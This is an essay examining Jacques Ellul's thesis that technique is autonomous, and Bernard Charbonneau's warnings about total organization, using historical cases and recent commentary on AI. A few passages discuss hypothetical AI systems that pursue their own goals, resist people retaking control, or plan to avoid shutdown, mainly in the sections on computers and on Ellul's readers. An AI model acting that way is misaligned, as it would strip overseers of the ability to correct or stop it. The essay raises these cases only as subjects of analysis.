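In *The Technological System*, the English edition of *Le système technicien* (1977), Ellul (1980) wrote that technique had passed beyond the "technological society" and become a system. He illustrated the change with two factories described by the French engineer Georges Seurat. In the old one, groups of machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, so a breakdown in one workshop did not stop the next. In the new one, each stage had a single huge machine, material flowed through without a pause, and information from every stage reached one control room. Nobody could alter or stop one part without affecting the rest.

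Ellul thought that techniques had come to depend on each other in this way, and that the computer did much to connect them. An airline that wants bigger aircraft, for example, needs longer runways, new loading equipment and more room in the terminal, and several organisations make those decisions. He added that Seurat's factory could not run without trained and responsible people, because a strike or sabotage would do immense damage. This is a small difficulty for his argument, because a few dozen people could stop such a system by walking out of a control room, even if its interdependence makes it hard to redirect.

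Ellul also argues in the book that technique is the key to modern society. He goes through the rival labels of his day, such as "industrial society", "postindustrial society" and "consumer society", and concludes that technique underlies each. Consumers buy because of advertising, which is a technique, and they buy mass-produced goods, which depend on techniques too. But almost anything widespread would pass this test. Advertising and mass production also depend on money and contract law, so an economist or a jurist could use the same reasoning to call either of those the key to modern society.

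In the 1977 book, Ellul separated the characteristics of technique as it stands, such as autonomy and unity, from those of its progress, such as self-augmentation and automatism. He also discussed the absence of feedback, meaning that the system does not correct its errors at their source. A thermostat provides feedback by turning the boiler down when the room gets too hot. But when cars congest a city, engineers tend to widen the roads, and few ask why so many people have to drive.

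### The argument step by step

Ellul never set out his case for autonomy as a numbered proof, but it comes to something like this:

1. Efficiency becomes the only standard that everyone accepts for choosing between methods.
2. Whoever declines the more efficient method loses ground to those who adopt it.
3. Techniques cause problems, and people turn to further techniques to solve them.
4. So no political or moral authority steers the development of technique as a whole.

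The French railways are a good test of Ellul's argument, since they began when he thought technique was taking over and their history is long enough to show what followed. The journey from Paris to Bordeaux took about two days by stagecoach, and well under a day once the railway reached Bordeaux in 1853. The poet Alfred de Vigny complained in 1844 that the world had shrunk, but that didn't matter to a wine merchant comparing freight rates. Efficiency prevailed over other standards, which is the first step in the argument. The second step, in which those who keep to the less efficient method are penalized, followed quickly. Coach companies lost their long-distance trade, and a merchant who stayed loyal to them paid more for slower delivery.

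In May 1842 an axle broke on a crowded train from Versailles, the carriages caught fire, and more than fifty passengers died, many of them because the company had locked the doors. The railways stayed open, but companies stopped locking passengers in, and engineers began to study why axles that looked sound broke after long use. Fast trains also needed a common time. Bordeaux set its clocks by the sun, about twelve minutes behind Paris, which did not matter to people travelling by coach. The railways ran on Paris time, and their timetables had already made it convenient by 1891, when parliament made it the legal time for the whole country.

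So far this fits Ellul very well, but his conclusion fits less well, because the French state did steer the railways. A law of 1842 fixed the main lines, most of them fanning out from Paris. From 1879 the government built thousands of kilometres of track to small towns, largely because their deputies wanted it, and many of these lines never paid for themselves. For half a century, politics shaped the network more than efficiency did. Then buses and lorries arrived, and in the late 1930s the new national railway company closed many of the rural lines to passengers. Ellul could say that efficiency won in the end, but a political decision had still given a villager with a train from 1885 to 1938 that service for most of a lifetime.

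The example also suggests that steps 1 to 3 do not establish step 4 on their own. They show why a single firm or town can't hold out, but not whether an authority could bind all the competitors at once. If every carrier has to obey the same speed limit, none loses by obeying it. Ellul therefore needs a further premise, that no authority is both large enough to bind everyone and free enough from technique to want to. He believed this because a state that large governs through statistics, experts and administration, and competes with other states. His premise is plausible, but it is a claim about how governments behave, and evidence could count against it.

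The first premise also has a gap, because a method can only be efficient at achieving some end, and someone has to choose that end. The railway companies wanted speed and profit, while the deputies wanted votes and a station. Ellul answered that the means gradually replace the ends. The New Atlantis illustrates this with standardized tests in American schools. The tests start as a way to find out what children have learned, but teachers then look for the most efficient way to raise scores, and the reasons for education recede. This does happen, but parents and teachers have noticed it and complained, so some people still have the original ends in mind.

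### Progress from causes, without a goal

Ellul held that technique advances from causes, not towards ends. According to Rognon, each innovation carries within it the conditions for the next, and the process loses all direction towards a purpose. For example, when Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960, his assistant called it "a solution looking for a problem". Physicists had built it because recent work had made it possible. Eye surgery and supermarket scanners came later, when other people looked for ways to use it.

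Individuals have goals throughout this process. Maiman wanted to be first, and the surgeon wants to repair a retina. Ellul's claim is about the combined result of their actions, which nobody aims at, just as drivers trying to get home create a traffic jam that none of them intends. Technique in his sense exists and works only through people's choices. It is independent of individuals only in that replacing one engineer or minister with another usually makes little difference to what comes next.

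Ellul's technique is autonomous in a different sense from the AI system in a takeover scenario, which would be pursuing an objective. One way to tell whether something has a goal is to see whether it tries another route when blocked. A chess player who can't attack on one side of the board will try the other, because he still wants to win. If chemists fail to improve a dye, they work on whatever else looks promising, and technique has no goal of its own to pursue by another route.

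Ellul sometimes described technique as if it were alive. In 1977 he wrote that it must be regarded as an "organism" and that it is an end in itself. But in the same book, after comparing the modern factory's information network to a brain, he warned that this was only a simile and that the structure "is not alive in any way". The warning fits his theory better, because no step in his argument requires technique to want anything.

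### Determinism and the monster

Many critics took Ellul for a fatalist. The historian Christopher Lasch wrote in 1970 of his "technological determinism", and another reviewer found something absurd in his tireless insistence that there was no way out. Ellul had tried to prevent this reading. He wrote in the book that he did not mean to show that human beings are determined, and compared himself to a doctor working in an epidemic. In a foreword he called his account a probable extrapolation that events might disprove, and said that things would go as he described if people did not pull themselves together. He allowed that a general war, an intervention by God, or enough people becoming aware of the threat might change the outcome.

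Ellul's forecast was conditional, so the critics were unfair to call it fatalistic. But he also wrote in the foreword that nothing an individual does or thinks can affect, "here and now", the way society, politics or the economy works. It is hard to see how people could pull themselves together if nothing any of them does has an effect. The most charitable reading is that one person's refusal makes no difference, as one person's vote usually doesn't, but a great many refusals would. The phrase "here and now" supports this reading, though if it is right, people have little reason to be the first to refuse.

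Ong's complaint about the monster concerns whether Ellul turned an abstraction into an agent. The philosopher Albert Borgmann made a related charge in 1984, that Ellul used technology "to explain everything" and left technology itself obscure. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, wrote in 2013 that it was time to drop "Technology" with a capital T and examine particular technologies. Ellul replied that some social realities do not depend on any individual. People accept this about prices without supposing that a price has a mind. Neither a wheat farmer nor a baker, for example, can set the price of wheat.

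Ellul's description of technique as autonomous is meaningful only if it can be restated as a claim about what people do. His sentence that technique "tolerates no judgment from without", for example, means in practice that an engineer who objects to a project on moral grounds will probably be overruled, and someone else will do the work. Anyone can check that claim by looking at how engineers and their employers behave. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, instead compared technology to a complex organism that often follows its own urges. *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology* (Lovasz, 2023) is more sober. It uses the work of the German sociologist Luhmann to describe technology as a self-referential system, autonomous from human beings and from society's other systems, a description that does not require technology to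 have urges.

Ellul's own politics also pose a problem for his argument. He campaigned against nuclear power stations, and Elwell reports his view that technocrats exercise dictatorial power, forcing their projects through by appealing to the necessity of progress. If so, some people do direct technique, and "you can't stop progress" is partly an excuse they find useful. Ellul might have answered that the excuse works only because the public already believes it. That would make the autonomy of technique as much a matter of belief as of engineering, which is roughly what he says in his theology.

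### Techniques that people refused

An early reviewer, a professor of sociology, said that nobody could falsify Ellul's thesis because it was largely true by definition. Some passages in the book support this criticism, because Ellul reinterprets apparent counterexamples to fit the thesis. He argues that jazz, which seems to liberate people, enslaves them, and that Maria Montessori's child-centred schools, which seem to encourage freedom, covertly adapt children to society. The New Atlantis calls such claims "rotten sociology" if taken at face value, but considers a kinder reading, shared by Wilkinson, on which Ellul exaggerated deliberately to show where things would end if nobody intervened. Exaggeration may be a good way to warn people, but it isn't evidence that technique already escapes control.

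Ellul granted that people can govern individual techniques and denied only that they govern technique as a whole, so a single ban doesn't refute him. Techniques that societies have rejected are the obvious place to look for counterexamples, but a fair test would be one that offered a real advantage and that people kept refusing for reasons other than efficiency.

Austria comes close. It finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978 its voters decided by a margin of about one per cent not to switch it on, and it has never run. Ellul could point out that the Austrians then built a coal-fired station nearby, replacing one technique with another. But they did give up a plant they had already paid for, and Austria has remained a rich country, so the second premise failed in this case.

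Biological weapons are a more ambiguous case. The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, much as Ellul would have predicted. Giving up the weapons did not put the Americans at a disadvantage, but they already had nuclear weapons and many of their officers thought germs unreliable, so they could do without them.

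After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, many governments banned the cloning of babies, mostly for moral reasons. They were under little pressure to relent, because a country with cloned babies has no advantage over its neighbours. This suggests that Ellul's argument is strong where rivals gain by adopting what others refuse, as in war and trade, because his second premise holds there. Elsewhere a refusal can last for decades. "Autonomy" is too strong a word for a pressure that varies this much, but the pressure is real, and it is greatest for the techniques that give their owners the most power.

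### Non-power and hope

Ellul wrote roughly as many theological books as sociological ones, and he meant the two groups to respond to each other. In his sociological books, he never appeals to God. Rognon pairs *The Technological Society* with *The Ethics of Freedom*, in which Ellul describes freedom as liberation by Christ, who allows people some distance from themselves. This differs from the freedom to act without hindrance, which technique amply provides.

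In Ellul's theology, technique has power over people because they have made it sacred. "It is not technique which subjugates us, but the sacred transferred onto technique," he wrote in *The New Demons*. People make sacrifices to efficiency and treat criticism of it as blasphemy, while believing that they are in charge. Ellul summed up their creed with a line from the physicist Dennis Gabor, "Whatever can be technically realized will be realized." A Christian's task is to profane this law by treating technique as only a means and declining some of what it makes possible.

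Ellul used the term "non-power" for choosing not to use a power one has, "even in the interest of defending one's own life". It differs from powerlessness, which is the lack of that capacity. His model was Jesus, who could have called on legions of angels at his arrest and did not. Rognon's everyday examples are driving more slowly than the car allows, refusing to compete at work, and teaching children to cooperate. For a society, non-power would mean not pursuing an innovation when nobody is sure of its effects.

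Ellul distinguished non-power from non-violence because campaigners had turned non-violence into a tactic. Once they defend Gandhi's methods by showing that those methods win, they have accepted efficiency as the standard, and they will have no reason not to pick up a gun when the methods stop winning. Ellul wrote that non-power is not efficient, and that for this very reason it is the only path critical of the technical system. His position is consistent, and it rightly targets the second premise of the autonomy argument. Someone who is willing to lose can refuse the efficient method, so that premise no longer applies to him.

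If scrupulous people follow Ellul's ethic of non-power and decline a dangerous technique, unscrupulous people may still adopt it, and the technique then goes ahead in worse hands. Ellul left it unclear how such an ethic would take effect across a society. He also wrote that "only non-power has a chance to save the world", which recommends non-power for its results, although he had objected to Gandhi's admirers for doing the same. A treaty would deal with the unscrupulous better, since each side gives up a power on condition that the others do. But a treaty requires inspectors and bargaining, so Ellul would probably have seen it as one more technique.

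Ellul relied instead on hope. In "On Dialectic" he reasoned that if a system embraces all human activities, nothing inside it can oppose it, so the opposition has to come from a God who stands outside. He told an interviewer that he described "a world without exit" in the conviction that God accompanies human beings throughout their history. He took from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard the idea that the two sides never merge into a harmonious whole, so a Christian has to repeatedly begin the work of getting free.

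This explains how Ellul could write so bleak a book without despairing, but it doesn't make the book's argument stronger. The reasoning in "On Dialectic" depends on the claim that technique has absorbed all of life. If it has absorbed only most of life, opposition can also start from whatever remains, and the Austrians didn't need to share Ellul's faith to vote against their power station.

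## Ellul on computers, 1977 to 1988

Besides his hope in God, Ellul for a few years saw the computer as a possible way out from within the technical system. In *Le système technicien* (1977) he argued that computers were joining separate techniques into one system, though people might conceivably use them to correct it. In *Changer de révolution* ("Changing Revolutions", 1982) he thought that new techniques, including small computers, could serve a decentralized society if a political upheaval came at the same time. By *Le bluff technologique* (1988) he believed this chance had passed.

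Ellul writes in *The Technological Bluff*, the English edition of his 1988 book, that he began a book on computers in 1978 but gave it up after two hundred pages because he was always two years behind the technology.

### Joining the files

In 1977 Ellul called the computer an enigma. Experts disagreed about whether it would destroy jobs or create them, and he saw no way to decide who was right. He was much surer of its main function, which was to let large organisations adjust to each other continuously through many computers exchanging information. He saw a single machine that calculates quickly as little more than a curiosity.

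Ellul knew that government departments guarded their secrets, but he thought they would have to connect their records if they used computers seriously. Suppose a family moves from Bordeaux to Pau. If the tax office, the benefits office and the police keep separate paper files, each learns of the move only when someone writes to it. Once computers link the files, a clerk who types in the new address changes what all three offices do. Ellul compared such a network to a nervous system, but warned readers not to take the comparison too far.

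This was a good forecast, and he also expected telephones, television and computers to merge into one system of communication. But he was wrong about the size of computers. He thought it ridiculous for a medium-sized business or a small research institute to own one, and approvingly quoted a remark that nobody digs a garden with a bulldozer. Apple began selling a successful home computer the same year.

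Ellul expected linked files to put every citizen's offences, operations and bank transactions in one place, and he thought that privacy laws would be useless. He argued that a government that respects people does not need such laws, and that one that feels threatened will evade them. France passed a privacy law in January 1978, after *Le Monde* had revealed an official plan to connect files through each citizen's identification number. Most governments fall between Ellul's two cases, and an official tempted to look at a file may hesitate if a court can punish him. But French police have used facial recognition illegally, which partly supports Ellul's argument.

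### Whether machines could think or decide

As Ellul described the division of labour in 1977, a person set the goal, wrote the program, gathered the data and decided what to do with the result, while the computer carried out the operations in between. He dismissed writers who claimed more for the computer, such as David Rorvik, who presented it as the next stage of evolution after man and credited it with friendships and mental crises.

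Some of Ellul's reasons were claims about what computers could do. Based on accounts he trusted, he considered machine translation a failure, and he dismissed chess-playing machines as fantasy. He held that computers had proved only theorems people already knew, and that they could not respond in the best way to events the programmer had not foreseen.

These claims have held up poorly, and two were already doubtful when he made them. Chess programs had been entering human tournaments since 1967. In 1976 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases and complete the first proof of the four-colour theorem, a problem that had been open for more than a century. By late 2026 AI systems were proving famous conjectures that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Ellul pictured a programmer who writes a rule for each situation.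 Engineers now train a system on examples, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until its answers improve, so it can often handle cases for which nobody wrote a rule.

His other reasons do not depend on performance. He took from the writer Georges Elgozy the idea that the human mind is special because it knows that it calculates and what its calculations mean. He also held that a human decision cuts a Gordian knot, whereas a computer can only solve a problem. A general deciding on war has incomplete information and has to allow for passions, such as the panic that blocked the French army in 1940. A program can win at chess or prove a theorem without knowing what it is doing, so the successes of 2026 don't settle whether Elgozy was right. Even if he was, a program can still do harm. One with access to a bank account can lose money by buying the wrong shares, whether or not the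 purchase counts as a decision.

Ellul treated the idea of machines that copy themselves in the same way. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how an automaton could, in theory, build a copy of itself. Ellul replied that someone still had to supply the instructions. That is true, but the person who starts a process cannot always stop it. In November 1988, the year *Le bluff technologique* appeared, the American graduate student Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of machines.

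Ellul also tried to explain why stories about evil machines are popular. He thought that viewers of films such as *2001*, in which a spaceship's computer kills members of the crew, reject the horrible technology on screen, feel vigilant, and then accept the real one, which is pleasant and gentle. He compared such films to an old military trick, in which attackers distract a citadel's defenders with trumpets and lights on one side while digging a mine on the other. This is an early version of the complaint that takeover scenarios distract people from present harms. However, Ellul gave no evidence about audiences, and his comparison assumes that the danger shown in the films is not real. If both dangers are real, people need to guard against both.

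By 1988 Ellul's position had changed slightly. He listed the relation between human and artificial intelligence among the great questions of the day, and in a chapter on why nobody can predict the future he considered how people might lose the power to decide. He suggested that when a ministry or a company collects more data than any person or committee can absorb, those in charge decide without the essential facts, even though these are somewhere in the network. Eventually computers might "talk to computers", since only they could take everything in, and they would make the decisions too, though Ellul added that "we have not yet reached that point."

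This passage is the closest Ellul comes to describing the AI agents of 2026, which read a company's messages, write its software and pass work to each other. In his account, people give up control because they cannot keep up, which could happen even if the machines had no wishes or feelings. A takeover scenario adds a system that pursues its own goal and resists when people try to take back control. Ellul did not consider such a system here, but the handover he described would make a takeover easier.

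### The missing feedback

Ellul argued in 1977 that the technical system fails to correct its errors at their source because it takes in information only about itself. To use a later example, the engineers of a video app know how many minutes people watch and can adjust the app every night to raise that number, but they have no data on the boy who fell asleep in class. Ellul's own example was housing. French builders kept putting up the same cheap blocks for twenty years after they were clearly disastrous to live in. The authorities added social services to help the residents, but this was one more technique and left the blocks unchanged.

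Ellul thought computers could help by recording such damage and tracing it to its cause. But a person would still have to carry the information back and change the original decision. He saw that this conflicted with the autonomy of technique, because an autonomous system does not accept correction from outside.

Eleven years later Ellul reported that nobody had tried. Computer scientists had worked on booking theatre seats from home and on guiding rockets. The Socialists, in power from 1981, had focused on nationalization and other nineteenth-century problems. "In fact, I think that the game is lost," he wrote. Instead of the correction he had wanted, he saw only two uncontrolled pressures. Governments and scientists speed up technique because they depend on it, and the economy slows it down because money runs out.

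Ellul probably despaired too early. British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly. Chemists had already blamed gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and in September 1987 governments agreed to cut production of them. People had measured damage far outside the industry and then changed what the industry made, which is feedback in Ellul's sense. He could have answered that manufacturers could develop substitutes, so this was one of the problems he had always admitted technique could solve. Harm seems easier to correct at its source when instruments can measure it and an alternative is affordable. Most of the harms people now attribute to AI, such as dependence or the loss of skill, are harder to measure than ozone.

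### An opening in 1982

In 1977 Ellul called the idea that computers would decentralize society a utopia that reassured people while the system took shape around them. He allowed that a computer might help individuals if it arrived in a desert, at "point zero of a society", rather than in a country already centralized and run by technicians. In *Changer de révolution* he asked whether a revolution could change those conditions.

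The publisher of *Mudar de revolução*, the Brazilian translation of Ellul's book, summarised him as arguing that Marx had expected communism to abolish the proletariat, but that industrial society itself produces proletarians, so the Soviet and Chinese revolutions had only made more of them. In the publisher's summary, computerization now made a far more radical revolution possible. In a sentence Vandenbroeck quotes in *Société technicienne*, Ellul wrote of seizing the positive potential of modern techniques, instead of seizing power, and directing it solely towards human liberation.

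A small workshop with a computer-controlled lathe, for example, can make short runs of parts that once needed a large factory, and with fewer hours of work. The workers all go home earlier if everyone shares the gain, but some lose their jobs if the owner keeps it. Ellul therefore tied his hope to a complete change in pay and distribution, inspired by the anarchists Proudhon and Bakunin. In an interview with Ranc (2020), the political scientist Patrick Chastenet recalls that Ellul, in the optimistic mood of the early 1980s, even imagined that higher productivity and the need to share work would lower the retirement age. The Socialist government did lower it, from 65 to 60, but did not adopt the rest of his programme.

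In the foreword to the 1988 book, Ellul complained that two authors had read *Changer de révolution* as a conversion. He said he had changed none of his analysis and had pointed out that new techniques could have good effects if society changed along with them, and that people had perhaps only months, at most a few years, to act. He wrote in the foreword that those years had "now passed."

Ellul was mostly right that he had been consistent, since both earlier books made the computer's benefits depend on politics. But in 1977 he saw no hope of meeting that political condition, and in 1982 he thought people could meet it, so his readers had some reason to see a change. He never explained why the chance had passed so quickly, and people went on founding cooperatives and writing free software for decades afterwards.

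Vitalis (2015), in *La « révolution numérique »*, uses Ellul to assess what came next. He argues that digital techniques created new spaces of freedom but also increased control over individuals, and did not provide a solid basis for a politics of liberation. That fits the web fairly well, since anyone with a cheap computer can publish, as a decentralizer would have wished, but a few companies own the sites where most people read.

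### The bluff

Ellul insisted that *technologie* strictly means discourse about technique, as biology means discourse about life. The bluff in the title *Le bluff technologique* is the talk of politicians, advertisers, journalists and technicians who present technique as the only answer to every problem, from unemployment and war to family life. The title does not mean that machines fail to work. It means that these speakers exaggerate the real possibilities a hundredfold and hide the drawbacks.

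Ellul noticed that three words kept recurring: "challenge", "stake" and "wager". They make people feel brave and free, as if they were choosing to take part. A minister who says that France must meet the computer challenge leaves out the possibility of declining it. Ellul's example was the French policy of teaching every child to use computers as preparation for modern work, although he thought few would ever find jobs in the field. He defined the field too narrowly, since office workers, nurses and mechanics all came to use computers. He also made the broader prediction that computers would do to services what automation had done to factories, but French employment grew by several million in the following decades. AI could turn out differently, because it may be able to do many of the new jobs too.

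Ellul's attack on talk of inevitability is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. He wrote that someone who disliked trains could still ride a horse, whereas a business that installs a computer has to adapt its offices, staff and suppliers to it, and nobody can ignore the machine. He also wrote that it was too late to change the course of technique. A salesman who says that AI is inevitable could quote him. Ellul answered that people show their freedom by recognising how little of it they have, and that the system is unstable enough to leave "little cracks of freedom". This is a reason to keep looking for openings, but Ellul still concedes much of the salesman's claim.

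Ellul was also too sure that new inventions change nothing basic. In 1977 he expected computing power to level off once it met ordinary needs. In 1988 he admitted that he had been wrong, since scientists wanted machines a thousand times faster, but he maintained that the technical system was the same as before. He wrote that someone with a motor wants to go fast, and that it makes no real difference whether he does 80, 120 or 180. But the difference matters to a driver approaching a bend. If greater ability lets machines do things that only people could do before, such as planning how to avoid a shutdown, anyone who follows Ellul in treating each advance as more of the same may miss a new danger.

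The same book also contains contrary advice. Ellul borrowed from Patrick Lagadec, a French specialist in industrial disasters, the idea that modern societies had become a "civilization of risk". A long record without accidents is weak evidence of safety when a single accident could be final. Ellul concluded that because nobody can forecast, people should treat the worst as probable and prepare a response to it in each case. He was thinking of nuclear power stations, chemicals and weapons, but his reasoning does not depend on the type of technology, so anyone who follows it cannot dismiss a takeover scenario merely because it is speculative.

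### Ellul's readers and AI

Recent readers of Ellul mostly stress how well AI fits his theory. *Affronter le siècle présent* (Presse régionale protestante, 2020) describes AI as exactly the runaway growth of technique that he foresaw. Caraco (2026) writes in *Jacques Ellul* that AI corresponds perfectly to Ellul's definition of the technical phenomenon, although Ellul saw only its beginnings. AI does fit the definition, but this proves little, because a filing system fits it too. Ellul foresaw a good deal about how computers would affect offices and governments, but much less about what they would be able to do.

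Caraco was reviewing two books that Chastenet, a friend of Ellul's, published in 2026. One is an anthology of more than 1,200 pages, which reprints *Le système technicien* with Ellul's study of propaganda and two religious works. The other collects papers from a conference in Bordeaux in 2024. Following Ellul, Chastenet calls on people to desacralize AI, against all the talk that presents it as inevitable. In a hospital, this would mean asking whether a diagnostic program helps patients before asking how soon the staff can adopt it. Caraco adds that Ellul's approach to action is more individual than collective, which is a serious limit when the decisions belong to companies and states. (The French groups that campaign against AI have tried to make collective use of him.)

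Vandenbroeck, of the Protestant theology faculty in Brussels, compares Ellul with Paul Tillich, a German-American Protestant theologian. She starts from the March 2023 open letter by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. She quotes its questions about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, and about nonhuman minds that might replace people and the loss of control over civilization. Others set the first two fears against the last two.

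The laboratories did not pause, and Vandenbroeck thinks that Ellul could have predicted it. Ellul had written that people apply a technique as soon as they have it, because their problems are urgent, and have no time to measure its effects. The episode supports his strongest argument, which concerns rivals who fear falling behind. It is weaker evidence about whether governments could impose a pause, since the letter was a non-binding appeal. Vandenbroeck does not treat the fear of losing control as a distraction, but she also sees a present harm in the illusion that people can communicate with an AI. Her remedy, taken from Ellul, is to cultivate inefficient things such as prayer, slowness and friendship. This would not restrain a laboratory, though it may protect a person from becoming machine-like.

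Others use Ellul to move attention back to human beings. Forsberg (2024) starts from his reading of St Paul's Letter to the Romans and asks how social media and AI are changing our humanity. Azaïs argues that the trouble with AI research is its poor image of people, whose reasoning it reduces to calculation, and that the myth surrounding AI is part of the technology. On this view, the danger is that people will come to behave like machines, and the robot rival is a fantasy. The concern about people is a plausible reading of Ellul, but dismissing the robot rival requires evidence about machines. Researchers' low view of human intelligence does not show that their systems will stay under control.

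Heystee, of Memorial University in Canada, responds to warnings about rogue AI from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety. He argues that they misunderstand the danger because machines are already out of control. But Ellul meant that no one directs the development of technique as a whole, even though anyone can switch off a particular machine, whereas Bostrom means that people might be unable to switch one off. If Ellul is right, Bostrom has more reason to worry, because companies that cannot stop competing are more likely to build the machine he fears.

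## Charbonneau on nature, the state and total organization

Bernard Charbonneau agreed with Ellul that nobody was directing the growth of technique, but he worried more about what would happen when governments had to direct it. He thought that if growth did enough damage, people would need so much supervision to survive that they would lose their freedom, and that they would consent because the alternative looked worse.

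He worked this out in *Par la force des choses* ("By the Force of Things"), a typescript of 1,100 single-spaced pages. He rewrote it from wartime drafts in the early 1950s and later drew on it for many of his books. He circulated *L'État* ("The State") himself around 1950, but no publisher issued it until 1987. *Le Jardin de Babylone* (1969) is about nature, and *Le Système et le chaos* (1973) covers the damage done by endless growth. In *Le Feu vert* ("The Green Light", 1980) he criticized the ecological movement from inside.

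### The great moult

Charbonneau called the change he had lived through *la Grande Mue*, the great moult. *Mue* can refer to a snake shedding its skin or a boy's voice breaking, so the word suits an involuntary change. In his chapter of the volume from the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour, Daniel Cérézuelle explains the term as the accelerating rise of human power in every field and compares its scale to the invention of farming. Charbonneau found the name "industrial revolution" too narrow because it puts economics first and dates the change from the nineteenth century.

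On this account, human power now grows under its own momentum, like a landslide, and tends to take in everything. Charbonneau's model was the First World War, in which governments mobilized factories, farms and forests as well as soldiers, and asked people to inwardly approve of what was destroying them. He insisted that a society can be total without being totalitarian. A country where permits, forecasts and inspections covered every field, journey and meal would be totally organized in his sense, even if it held free elections.

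### How repair leads to control

Charbonneau argued that people gain the power to alter rivers, cities and soils faster than they learn what the alterations will do, so growth throws both nature and society into disorder. The equipment they come to rely on is powerful, complicated and easy to break, so those in charge have to foresee whatever might go wrong, including what other people might do. They therefore hire experts, collect statistics and write rules of conduct. Because the damage crosses borders, only something like a world state could eventually manage it, yet growth continues and brings new disorder. Charbonneau wrote in *Le Jardin de Babylone* that the network of laws would have to cover every inch of the globe, and that people would exchange the inhumanity of nature for that of "a totalitarian police".

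In this account, no one has to want power over others. Each official is fixing a real problem, which makes the process hard to oppose at any particular step.

Charbonneau did not conclude that people should abolish the state. In extracts that Bernard-Maugiron reprints, he says that a society without laws and police would sink into a chaos more crushing than the constraints they impose. But he adds that political organization can itself produce the disorder it remedies, and that "beyond a certain point" it oppresses people more than the original disorder did. He does not say in these extracts how to recognize that point.

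Farming was one of Charbonneau's examples. In 1968 Sicco Mansholt, the European commissioner for agriculture, proposed that millions of people leave farming so that those who remained could run larger, more modern farms. In *Le mouvement écologiste*, Charbonneau (1974) blamed this plan for liquidating farming and spreading agricultural chemicals across Europe. By 1971, he says, Mansholt was attacking pesticides and growth in *Le Monde* without asking whether his plan had anything to do with them. The accusation is exaggerated, since governments adopted only a weak version of the plan and farmers were already buying chemicals. Charbonneau's explanation of why industry would clean up its pollution is more convincing. Factories need usable water, so they would have to stop if nobody cleaned the rivers, and he expected cleaning up pollution to become "the great business of tomorrow".

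Later events in Brittany closely follow the mechanism Charbonneau described. Farmers there raised pigs and poultry intensively, nitrates from manure and fertilizer ran into the sea, and green algae rotted on the beaches. Farmers once judged the soil by eye, but under a European law of 1991, those in such areas have to plan and record the fertilizer they spread and keep to permitted dates. Since 2023 governments have also used satellite images to check what is growing in subsidized fields. No one set out to monitor farmers this closely, and the algae still come back despite the controls.

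### Ecology as the last reason for control

Charbonneau campaigned for nature for decades, but he thought its defenders could finish organizing it. In *Le Jardin de Babylone* he remarks that explorers who love wild places prepare the route of the motorway, and that a camper who loves empty beaches founds a village of tents. Eurozine's *You can get on a plane* similarly describes his view of tourism as a genuine wish to escape the city that brings the city along. A 2020 piece in the Quebec magazine *Liberté* uses *Le Jardin de Babylone* to argue that the technical system opens nature to people only after regulating it, and then as a recreational annexe for those who can pay.

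The Sugiton cove near Marseille is a milder case. So many visitors were eroding its soil that since 2022 the national park has required people to book one of 400 free daily places in high summer. The rule protects the cove and is probably reasonable, but it means that people who want to be alone by the sea there must first make a reservation.

Charbonneau's suspicion of official ecology went further. He wrote in 1974 that France's ruling caste had given the movement a "green light" in 1970, when newspapers opened environment columns and the government prepared a new ministry. He thought industry needed to control its own pollution to go on growing, and that the authorities wanted to distract young people who found the resulting world unlivable. Industry's need to control pollution is enough to explain the official interest. Editors and ministers may also have noticed the pollution themselves,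 and their sudden interest is poor evidence that anyone had planned the movement.

That July he also criticized ecologists for running the agronomist René Dumont for president. He preferred a free federation of local committees with no figurehead. Ingrand quotes his later warning in *Le Feu vert* that ecologists, as they grow older, imagine they can transform society by using its methods, although society consists mostly of those methods. In the same book, Charbonneau joked that people would soon have to apply for subsidies to carry out the revolution.

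Charbonneau's most serious warning in *Le Feu vert* was about what he called ecofascism, which he thought governments of the left or the right might adopt as land and resources ran short. Citizens can reject national glory or economic growth as a goal much more easily than they can reject survival, so a government that acts in the name of survival can ask for almost anything. In the essay "Nature et liberté", he wrote that someone who sees only nature can, in the end, preserve it only by eliminating the human stranger who disturbs its harmony.

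Charbonneau thought the danger was real. He wrote an essay on the atomic bomb in 1945, and in *L'État* he considered how humanity might end its own world. In Roy's summary, *Le Système et le chaos* describes a path to global technocratic dictatorship, planetary environmental collapse, or both. Charbonneau wanted people to avoid both by limiting their own power while they could still choose to.

A limit also needs a policeman to enforce it, but it may give him less to do. An inspector can check fairly easily that nobody sells a banned pesticide, whereas a permitted one needs rules about doses, weather, distances from houses and protective clothing, and people to check all of them.

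### Where regulation stopped short

The history of leaded petrol supports this distinction and is evidence against the idea that every repair requires more supervision. Oil companies added lead to petrol from the 1920s, and it poisoned people who breathed the exhaust. Governments lowered the permitted amount of lead and then banned it. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and 1991. Officials had to inspect refineries and fuel, but they did not need to watch drivers, who mostly just used a different pump.

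Road accidents were harder to reduce without changing anyone's habits. Charbonneau had attacked cars in *L'Hommauto* (1967), whose title fuses the French words for man and car. Bernard-Maugiron reports that in Bordeaux, Charbonneau's own city, the number of cars doubled every ten years after the war, and that the city turned its finest squares into car parks and ran as many as ten lanes of traffic along the river. More than 18,000 people died on French roads in 1972. The government then brought in seat belts, speed limits, breath tests and, from 2003, automatic cameras. By 2024 deaths had fallen to about 3,200, although traffic had more than doubled. These measures did increase control, and cameras that read number plates can be used for other purposes. But drivers still go where they like, and most would surely accept the cameras to save so many lives.

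Bordeaux, which had scrapped its electric trams after the war, also removed some of the cause by opening a new network in 2003 and giving much of the riverside back to pedestrians. This work by planners and engineers was itself a kind of organization, but it left residents with fewer cars to organize their lives around.

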